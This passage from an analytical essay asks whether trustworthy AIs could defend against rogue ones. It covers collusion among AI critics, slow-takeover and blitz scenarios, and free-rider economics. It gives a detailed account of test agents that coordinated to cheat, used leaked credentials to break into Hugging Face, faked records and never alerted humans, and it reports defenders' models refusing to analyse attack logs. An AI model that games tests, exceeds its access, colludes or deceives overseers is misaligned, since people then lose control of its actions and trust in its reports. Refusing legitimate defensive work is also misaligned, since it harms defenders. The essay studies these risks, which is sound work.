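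This last result is a problem for policing, since people would probably choose the best models as police. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but around 20% received none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected. Still, the result shows that applying to 20 firms can give an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

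Comparing the models with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to AIs. Two models can also share a mistaken belief about chemistry without sharing any aims. These results make it more plausible that models from different companies would share a flaw in their aims, but do not show that they do. There are other reasons to suspect a shared flaw. Developers tend to copy methods that have worked for others, because a failed training run is expensive, and agents from more than one developer broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

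Shared mistakes are especially damaging when AIs vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A panel of AIs voting on whether another AI is dangerous could therefore do worse than its best member. It might do much better if each member had to produce evidence that people could check.

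The number of major suppliers is also closer to three than to ten. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses and estimated that Anthropic had 32% of their use of language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The 88% given earlier for the three companies is a later figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, of 100 executives at large companies. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% of spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

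Each investor's survey ranked a company that the investor had funded first, although one measured use and the other measured money. Both still found that three companies had most of the market. With only three developers, two unreliable ones are enough to put the reliable systems in the minority. If each developer has the same 20% chance of failure, the chance that most of them fail is 10% with three developers and 0.6% with ten, even if the failures are independent.

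### What rivalry uses instead of alignment

The rivalry version does not require anyone to make a good AI, so something else must keep people safe. Karnofsky proposes what he calls *AI checks and balances*, which he thinks could protect human interests even if no single AI would be safe by itself. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell honest candidates from schemers, but if the candidates evaluate one another, the child may only have to check some basic facts.

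Karnofsky's longer essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* explains how a developer might set this up. The developer would reward some AIs for showing that others were lying or that their plans were harmful. An AI critic may have an advantage over a human one because it thinks more like the system it is checking. To catch a lie that people would miss, it needs only the particular ability that made the lie possible.

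Like Drexler, Karnofsky wants the critics to differ as much as possible. Training could penalise some critics heavily for false alarms and others for missing a problem. Only some might be able to examine the internal workings of other AIs, and some might lack random facts that the rest knew. An AI that wanted to deceive people would then have trouble predicting which critics would notice the deception.

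This scheme shares two problems with Drexler's: people may be unable to judge the critics' accusations, and the critics may collude. It may also work well at first, then fail once AIs can do things that people cannot follow. Karnofsky considers it a major open question whether collusion would ruin the idea.

AI critics might collude even without a bargain to divide up the human share of the world. If training leaves each AI wanting high scores for itself, a critic gains by exposing another AI. But if training leaves them all wanting high scores for AIs in general, a critic gets what it wants when AIs take over, without being promised anything. The same rewards might produce either result, and the AIs might behave the same way in both cases until they had a real chance to take over.

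Rivalry between AIs requires a limited kind of alignment, because their aims have to conflict and keep conflicting. Developers who create these conflicts through training must be able to shape an AI's aims at least that much. If they leave the conflicts to chance, they have to hope that the AIs won't resolve them in ways that harm people.

*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects more broadly that Karnofsky's tools are very similar to those people have used to build human institutions, and that few of those institutions have reduced existential risk instead of increasing it. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from audits and committees. But a developer can copy an AI auditor, test it on planted cases and partly examine how it works, which no government can do with its staff.

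Karnofsky does not think the checks have to be perfect. Even a slightly higher chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile. AIs that earn rewards for reporting security weaknesses would probably report some real ones, even if they were conspiring to hide the most important ones. And if people were overwhelmed by AIs accusing one another, they would at least have good evidence that something was seriously wrong.

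### How much trusted AI institutions need

Resilience seems to be the least circular version, because an air filter or a paper backup has no aims of its own. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) sort defences into those that need no AI, those that need AI too weak to take over the world, and those that need AI that could take it over. People could use the last kind only if the AI were reliably *intent-aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is good for others. An AI police force, army or security service would have to be intent-aligned with the country's political leaders.

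Resilience therefore requires more or less trust in AI depending on which defences people need. Air filters require none, and even software patches written by AI require little until there are too many to test.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches a week for a water company and secretly puts a flaw into 1% of them. Engineers can thoroughly test 50 randomly chosen patches each week. They have about a 40% chance of finding a flaw in the first week and a 99% chance of finding one within ten weeks. By then, the AI could have installed around 100 flawed patches. The engineers would probably discover slow sabotage, but they could easily miss an attack that needed only one week.

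*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines people as being in control if they can set goals and reliably achieve them. This does not always require direct control of AI. A town could keep control of its water supply without controlling every AI, provided that none of them could stop the water. But if the town relies on an AI to run the supply, that AI's goals must be sufficiently aligned with the town's. An institution therefore needs trustworthy AI for any essential work that people can neither do nor check in time. There will be more of this work as institutions hand over more tasks to AI and as attacks get faster.

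### If alignment were solved

Barten and Martin also conclude that a world with many AIs may face an existential threat even if researchers solve alignment. Seth Herd made a detailed case for this in August 2024, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* His argument has three steps:

1. The first AIs with human-level general ability will probably take orders from the people in charge of them. Herd thinks it is easier to build an AI that follows instructions than one that cares about everyone, and people who run AI projects like power.
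2. Those people probably won't use their AIs to stop everyone else from building similar ones. That would require sabotage followed by elaborate surveillance, which could fail or start a nuclear war, and they may not have the nerve to try.
3. AIs that can improve themselves will therefore spread to more and more people, until someone tells one to hide, improve itself and take over.

Better network security might not help, because the AI could build its own factories underground or far from Earth and develop new weapons there. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, since it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The game has only one round, so the threat of later punishment cannot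 deter anyone, and the number of players keeps growing.

Suppose each person who commands such an AI has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering a successful attack. The chance of at least one successful attack in ten years is then about 5% with five such people and about 63% with a hundred. In the earlier toy model, by contrast, more independent systems could withstand a stronger attacker. The results differ because Herd assumes that a surprise attack usually succeeds, however many defenders there are.

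Several readers challenged Herd's reasoning. One thought it contradicted itself: if the first attack wins, whoever builds the first AI could use the same power to stop anyone else from building one, and if that is too hard, an attacker could not stay in control either. The reply was that stopping everyone else might succeed but be so bloody that people keep putting it off, and that the worst person might then do it. Another reader accepted that biotechnology might favour attackers this strongly but doubted that other fields did.

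A third reader expected the AIs to warn their principals that a fight to the finish would end in disaster and to suggest ways of cooperating. Such advice could make war less likely, but an obedient AI might still have to carry out the orders of a principal who ignored it.

Herd acknowledges that the world has so far survived a similar nuclear standoff, though with only nine countries taking part. After the discussion, he thought that a handful of governments with obedient superintelligent AIs could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found a way to cooperate that no human had thought of. He hopes that leaders will recognise the danger, agree to stop further development and share the benefits of the AIs they already have.

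Many of the disasters Herd describes would not be AI takeovers by Christiano's definition, because a person would still be giving the orders. But Herd's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes that good AI will protect people, since an intent-aligned AI defends people only if its principal wants it to.

An AI that refused on moral grounds to start a war might be safer but less obedient. Barak chooses obedience, and notes that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Barak wants people to write the rules and decide when to break them, but he admits that someone could write a specification telling an AI to do as much harm as possible.

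### The price of avoiding the circle

The slogan that good AI will stop bad AI is circular because it takes the good AI for granted. The policing version avoids this circularity if its supporters can show that most leading developers will get alignment roughly right and won't all fail for the same reason. But the second condition conflicts with Hanson's explanation that rivals stay about equally advanced because they copy one another's methods, since more copying makes a shared flaw more likely. Developers could keep their safety methods different, but some would have to use methods they thought were worse.

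The argument from rivalry also avoids circularity, because it can start from AIs that nobody trusts. But if those AIs stop competing, people may have no reliable AI on their side. The argument from resilience depends least on alignment when people can build the defences or check them themselves. Those defences may be too slow or too weak against a very capable AI, and stronger ones would require people to trust an AI that could itself take over.

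## Whether defenders of equal strength can stop a rogue

Even trustworthy defenders could lose if attacking is much easier than defending. In July 2025, Barten and Martin asked whether intent-aligned AIs could protect people from an equally capable AI that was trying to take over. They began with the familiar security problem that defenders have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs to find only one.

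### A slow takeover and a sudden attack

Barten and Martin consider two kinds of attack. In a slow takeover, people first come to depend on the AI throughout the economy, and perhaps in government and the armed forces. The AI hides its aims, gains control of resources such as automated factories, and attacks once people can no longer resist.

A "blitz" is a sudden attack by an AI that is still in the laboratory or has only just left it. The AI is superhuman at something like hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It exploits existing weaknesses in power grids, banks or communications, trying to cause enough chaos to survive and gather resources.

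A sudden attack would often be a poor bet, but Barten and Martin think an AI might try one anyway. An AI that expects people to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to none. It might also overestimate its own abilities, or want something less than control of the world.

Defenders would probably find a sudden attack easier to beat than a slow takeover, because the AI would have few resources and would be hard to overlook. In a slow takeover, they would have to notice that a useful and apparently obedient system was gathering power. Barten and Martin illustrate this with an invented logistics AI that passes every alignment test and then quietly copies itself to other companies' computers. One monitoring system picks up unusual network traffic, and another finds that the AI is using too much computing power. People isolate the AI in time only because a crisis centre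 puts the two reports together.

### One weak domain can be enough

Barten and Martin describe defences for several kinds of target, and call their estimates of who has the advantage speculative:

- For computer systems, AI could spot intrusions, respond to them automatically and help to prove mathematically that important code does what it should.
- In biology, they think attackers currently have a strong advantage, and that AI could add to it by designing new pathogens quickly. Defenders could watch for outbreaks, develop vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA.
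- For physical infrastructure, such as power grids and data centres, defenders could improve monitoring, stop hostile drones and respond faster to damage.

Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they recommend several layers of defence. But if winning in one domain is sufficient for a takeover, strong defences in the others will not help. They call this a theorem, although it follows from the meaning of "sufficient". The hard question is whether winning in any one domain would be sufficient, and biology is the most plausible candidate.

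A calculation with invented numbers shows that extra protection does the most good in the weakest domain. Suppose a rogue attacks in five domains and needs to win in only one. Each domain has two independent layers of defence, and each layer stops 90% of attacks. The rogue's chance of success is then 4.9%. If one domain has only one layer, the chance rises to 13.5%. Adding a third layer to each of the other four domains reduces it only to 10.4%, while adding one layer to the weak domain brings it back to 4.9%.

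### Laws that bind only the defender

A defender that obeys its principals normally has to obey the law as well. Barten and Martin compare five kinds of organisation that might run one:

| Who runs the defensive AI | Main legal limit |
|---|---|
| A private security company | It has little authority outside its clients' own systems |
| The police | They can act only after somebody breaks a law, and only on their own territory |
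| An army | It cannot normally act against its own country's citizens, and action abroad may count as war |
| A security service | Its secret operations could start a conflict if another country discovers them |
| A head of government who relies heavily on AI, or an AI in that role | The constitution limits what the government may do |

A rogue AI can steal money, break into computers and deceive people. If it could win power through legal persuasion alone, the police would have no grounds to stop it. Defenders may also need the consent of the AI's owner, who might not believe it is dangerous. If the law let defenders use only a fifth of their strength, the break-even attack advantage in the toy model's first example would fall from 8.55 to 1.7.

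The law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire staff and ask other companies or the authorities for help, while a rogue has to get most of these things by theft or deception. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance between the two sides is uncertain and varies by domain.

### Software in the long run

Naam is more optimistic about software in the long term, although he expects intrusions to get worse before defenders catch up.

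One reason to agree with him about the long term is that repairs last. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders' AIs find and fix half of the remaining ones each month. After ten months, only about one is left. If programmers also add 20 new flaws a month, the number settles at about 40, which is far fewer than 1,000 but still gives an attacker many ways in. Slow deployment adds to the danger. If both sides find a flaw on the same day, but the attacker uses it within an hour and the defender needs ten days to install the repair, the system is exposed for ten days even though the two sides are equally skilled.

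Naam could be right about software without contradicting Barten and Martin. Better code would close off one route for a rogue AI, but it wouldn't stop a new pathogen, and people would still leave passwords where others can find them. A break-in in July 2026 depended on that kind of carelessness and on previously unknown flaws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about defence against real AI agents comes from three main accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' actions and OpenAI's response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research. METR took no payment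 from OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

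The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal OpenAI system that stored software. Some of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 26 June, agents in a test took administrator control of the same system.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on duty traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the system as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their access until their heavy use crashed the system late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and repaired the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed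 on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

On 8 July, a new group of agents began exchanging messages on a new board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat.

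The agents organised themselves quickly, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. They developed standard messages for pausing or vetoing a plan, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They then spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained this way.

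That search led the agents to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful information about the test. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. On 11 July the agents entered the company's internal systems, and about 700 eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator control of several groups of machines. They copied four private collections of code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

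Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by then all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were taking over more of its own systems. While investigating, its staff found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own models were probably involved, and told the public the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging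 Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI's public disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's.

The accounts differ slightly on what the agents were trying to do. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues agree, but think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so many had both motives. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

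### Agents that stood by

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but few seem to have refused. Many were not running at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active, more than 90% soon took part, some only briefly.

Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part at all because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

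No agent alerted a human. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. The search could have missed cases because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI tools they described as often unreliable.

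If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting someone, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one alert. But the agents were not independent, because nearly all were copies of one model and they could read one another's messages. In Drexler's terms, a shared flaw probably mattered far more than the number of agents. The agent that declined told nobody, and a single agent's refusal can expose a conspiracy only if that agent also tells someone.

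This is evidence against expecting AIs to report one another without special preparation. It is weaker evidence against a well-designed AI police force, because OpenAI had not asked any of these agents to watch the others or given them an obvious way to report misconduct. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate, and some of its agents had trained while the earlier message board was in use. Models from competing developers might behave differently if they were told to look for misconduct.

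### Who noticed and how quickly

People noticed some stages of the incident much sooner than others. Each delay in the table is counted from the start of the activity in that row.

| Activity | Who noticed | How long it took | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes in training (12 May) | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | No lasting repair: agents were exchanging notes in late June |
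| Agents take over an internal OpenAI system (26 June) | A monitoring tool, then staff | One day to the first alert, nine days to shutdown | The system crashed and staff took it offline |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (11 July) | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | About two days or less, with public disclosure after five | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
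| The same break-in, traced to its source | OpenAI staff, with information from Hugging Face | Nine days, with public disclosure after ten | The break-in was already over, but OpenAI shut down the test and later the model |
| Agents take over more of OpenAI's systems (escalation on 19 July) | A monitoring tool, then staff | The same day | Staff cut off the agents' access and began rebuilding the systems |

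Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI did. OpenAI's tools had raised an alert within a day of the takeover in June, but the company took 23 days from that alert to link its agents to the break-in and shut down the test. It was slow to work out what the alerts meant and to decide to act. In Barten and Martin's story, a crisis centre connects two reports in time, but at OpenAI the people who might have kept the tests closed did not learn why the message board mattered.

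Hugging Face was faster, but still too slow to prevent serious access. The agents spread widely through its systems in less than 13 hours over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. A defender with excellent AI can still respond too late if nobody is available to act on the AI's warnings.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own computers, but only OpenAI could shut them down. According to OpenAI's report, on 19 July agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

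All five rows come from one series of events at one developer, so they cannot show how often defenders win. The table also leaves out any intrusion that nobody noticed. These agents posted tens of thousands of messages and crashed the system they were using, and a quieter group might have gone undetected for longer.

### When the defender's AI refuses

Hugging Face used AI models to sort through its security data, and they helped detect the attack. It then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, to find out what they had reached and which credentials they had taken. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but both blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

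The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The model finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the model as helping to battle the attack, but Hugging Face's own account says the model did the analysis after other AI tools had raised the alarm.

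Forlini notes that GLM-5.2 was reportedly about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the attack. So a defender does not always need the strongest model. But reconstructing an attack from a complete record is easier than stopping one in progress, so Hugging Face's success at reconstruction is only limited evidence that a defender could stop an attack.

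OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the attacking agents to test them, while Hugging Face had to defend itself using commercial models with their safeguards in place. Barten and Martin were concerned about laws that bind only the defender, and here a company's usage rules had a similar effect. But the law gave Hugging Face some help. The agents were also using a customer's account at the computing company Modal, and Hugging Face could ask Modal to shut them out.

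People drew different lessons from the refusals. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that "defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His company depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In its written disclosure, the company was more cautious and said that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, also argued that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty.

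The US government had been trying to limit access to such abilities. In June 2026 it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after it heard that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show its safeguards were strong enough. A staged release gives developers time to find weaknesses in the safeguards, but it also keeps the model from defenders who are not approved to use it.

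Checking who is asking could reduce the conflict. In an invented example, 900 defenders and 100 attackers each ask a model to analyse attack code. If the model refuses everyone, it helps neither the attackers nor the defenders. If the developer checks identities and approves 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, the model helps 720 defenders and 5 attackers. The other 180 defenders still need an alternative, and a company that applies for approval during an attack may get it too late.

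Hugging Face therefore advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. Attackers can run the same open model, so this gives defenders only equal access. Keeping a model ready also costs money. One reader of the disclosure asked how small organisations without Hugging Face's hardware were supposed to manage, and another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small, specialised computers. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview did give defenders a head start, but only the partners it had selected.

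### Cheating and takeover

None of the agents in this case is known to have been trying to take over the world, or even to survive after the test. They were trying to pass it, and almost any ordinary goal might have led them to the same stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

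The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. A rogue that had copied itself to rented or stolen machines would be much harder to remove. OpenAI also thinks the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Even if so, these safeguards would not protect anyone from a model that goes rogue during research, before the developer has put them in place.

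The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They did try to deceive the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Wijk and colleagues saw agents test such falsifications only in small and obvious ways, though better ones would have been harder to find. A rogue trying to avoid shutdown could deceive its human overseers in the same way, and the delays in the table might then be much longer.

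The break-in resembles Barten and Martin's sudden attack in some respects. It started inside a laboratory, and the agents were very good at hacking but had no long-term plan. It is some evidence of how quickly people detect and respond to that kind of attack. But Hugging Face did not have to defeat agents that were fighting to stay in its systems, since many of them stopped for unrelated reasons before the company locked out the rest. If they had kept running, moved to other computers and tried to gain lasting control, Hugging Face would have needed help from other companies before it knew whose agents they were.

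## Whether defenders would act together

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had moved to rented machines and kept fighting, other companies would have had to decide how much to spend on another company's problem. Some people expect such help to come naturally. The blogger NonZeroSumJames argues in *The Natural Alliance of Everyone Else* that individuals who want to survive will always outnumber those who need to dominate, and that the majority, which could include AIs, will rightly see a would-be ruler as a threat. This explains why almost everyone would want a rogue AI stopped, but not why anyone in particular would pay to stop it.

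### Protection as a public good

Economists call something a *public good* if people who don't pay for it still benefit, or if supplying it to one person makes it available to others at little extra cost. Stopping a rogue AI has both properties. A company that finds and shuts one down also protects its competitors and people who never heard of the danger. But that company alone pays for the staff and computing power, and it risks retaliation from the rogue, or a lawsuit if the system turns out to be harmless. Other companies may prefer to *free-ride*, which means benefiting from protection that someone else pays for.

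The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act in their shared interest. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually too small to give anyone a reason to pay voluntarily. This is why governments collect taxes instead of asking for donations. Members of a small group may make real sacrifices, but they still tend to contribute too little. Suppose that a rogue AI would cost ten companies $8 million each, and that stopping it would cost $10 million. Together the companies would save $70 million by stopping it, but a company that paid the full $10 million itself would lose $2 million more than if it did nothing.

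*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to countries. Its example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence but value it differently. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 40. If they form an alliance and keep buying these amounts, each has 140 units, which is more than either thinks worth the price. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 100. Little Atlantis then has no reason to buy any, so Big Atlantis ends up buying all 100. The result is less extreme if countries also consider how much of their income they have already spent, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

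Olson and Zeckhauser compared this prediction with NATO members' defence budgets for 1964. By their figures, the United States had 60% of the combined income of fourteen members but did about 71% of their defence spending. Countries with larger economies generally spent a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies, was the main exception, and the correlation rises to 0.73 without it.

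Applied to AI, this suggests that one or two of the largest companies or governments would do most of the defending against a rogue system. Smaller developers might contribute little even if their models were nearly as capable, which would lower *m*, the share of reliable systems that mobilise in time in the toy model.

Olson and Zeckhauser also described an exception. In an all-out war, a country may want so much defence that it does not cut back when its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States contributed more and more to the Allied side. Companies might similarly stop free-riding once a rogue AI was openly attacking them, but free-riding would then be worst before the attack, when preparation is easiest.

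### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The harm from free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In Varian's analogy, a city's safety may depend on the total effort put into one wall, on the lowest point of that wall, or on the highest of several walls. Each case fits a different task in stopping a rogue AI.

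| Protection depends on | Task | Whose choice decides the outcome | Effect of more defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's effort added together | Sharing warnings | Whoever gains most relative to cost | None, unless a newcomer can work more cheaply |
| The weakest member | Securing computers that a rogue could seize | Whoever gains least relative to cost | Protection falls if a newcomer finds security more expensive |
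| The best single effort | Developing a countermeasure | Whoever gains most relative to cost | None, unless a newcomer can work more cheaply |

Warnings are more useful when combined, because one company may see strange network traffic while another sees an unusual payment. Suppose a disaster is certain if nobody collects such reports, and each $1 million spent on collecting them cuts the remaining risk by 63%. A company that would lose $10 million in the disaster keeps spending until the risk is 10%, because beyond that point another dollar reduces its expected loss by less than a dollar. If ten such companies act separately, the risk stays at 10%, because once one has paid to reach that level, the others have no reason to add anything. If they acted together, they would keep spending until the risk was 1%.

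An early announcement can make this worse. Suppose there are only two companies, and the second would lose $8 million. If they decide at the same time, the first pays for everything and reduces the risk to 10%. But if the first can publicly commit to doing nothing, the second pays instead and reduces the risk only to 12.5%. Varian advises having the members that gain least relative to their costs commit first. A coalition might therefore collect more from its members if it asked the reluctant ones to contribute before its richest member announced a large contribution.

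A rogue AI that only needs somewhere to run can choose the worst-protected computers. If 2% of organisations find good security too expensive, a group of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of a hundred has an 87% chance. In Varian's weakest-link model, nobody protects their own part of the system better than the weakest member does, because the extra effort would be wasted. This doesn't fully apply to AI, because a power company still benefits from keeping a rogue out of its own grid when other organisations are poorly protected. The model therefore describes a rogue's chance of surviving somewhere much better than its chance of seizing a particular target.

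Only one defender needs to develop a countermeasure, such as a reliable way to detect copies of a rogue AI, for all of them to benefit. But the organisation that does the work may not be the one best placed to do it. In Varian's model, the work falls to the member with the most to gain relative to its own costs, even if another could do it at lower cost. The developer of a rogue model would usually find it easiest to investigate, because it has the weights and the training records, but a victim may have more reason to start. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack on it before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

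Varian also considers an attacker who responds to the defence. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to stake. Otherwise the attacker keeps attacking, and the defender has to defend as hard as it can. A group with more at stake than a rogue can therefore fail to deter it if each member considers only its own loss. Suppose that a unit of effort costs everyone 1, that a rogue would gain 50 by winning, and that ten companies would each lose 10. The ratio is 0.02 for the rogue and 0.1 for each company acting for itself, so the rogue keeps attacking. If the ten acted as one, they would have 100 at stake and a ratio of 0.01, and the rogue would give up.

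### The volunteer's dilemma

Some tasks need only one defender to act, such as raising an alarm or cutting off a data centre. Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. If at least one of *n* players acts, every player gets a benefit *b*. Each player who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything. Diekmann connected the game with research by psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

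The best outcome is for exactly one player to act, but without a leader or an agreement the players have no way to decide who. If they are all alike, each may act with some probability. Call the probability that a player stands by *q*. A player who acts is sure of *b* − *c*. A player who stands by gets *b* unless all the others stand by too, so it can expect *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>). Players have no reason to change their behaviour when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

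*q* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*n*−1)</sup>

The chance that all *n* players stand by is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, or

(*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>

The table gives the results when acting costs a tenth of the benefit.

| Possible defenders | Chance that a given defender acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

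A lone defender always acts, because nobody else will. With either ten or a hundred defenders, about 2.3 act on average. But each defender decides independently, so sometimes nobody acts. The chance of this rises toward *c*/*b*, which is 10% here, as the group grows. Each newcomer makes the others a little less willing to act, and this reduction outweighs the chance that the newcomer will act. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly concludes that adding backups to a system that depends on people can make it less reliable, because each person relies on the others.

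Defenders have to act on warnings, and most warnings are false. This raises *c*/*b*, which would otherwise be close to zero because the benefit of preventing a takeover is enormous. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion in a takeover and cutting off a suspect system costs it $50 million. If it is sure the threat is real, *c*/*b* is 0.005, and the chance that none of ten such companies acts is about 0.3%. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the threat is real, the expected benefit is $500 million, *c*/*b* rises to 0.1, and the chance that nobody acts is 7.7%. Better evidence therefore makes each defender less willing to wait for the others, as well as helping defenders choose the right target.

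### Unequal defenders and real groups

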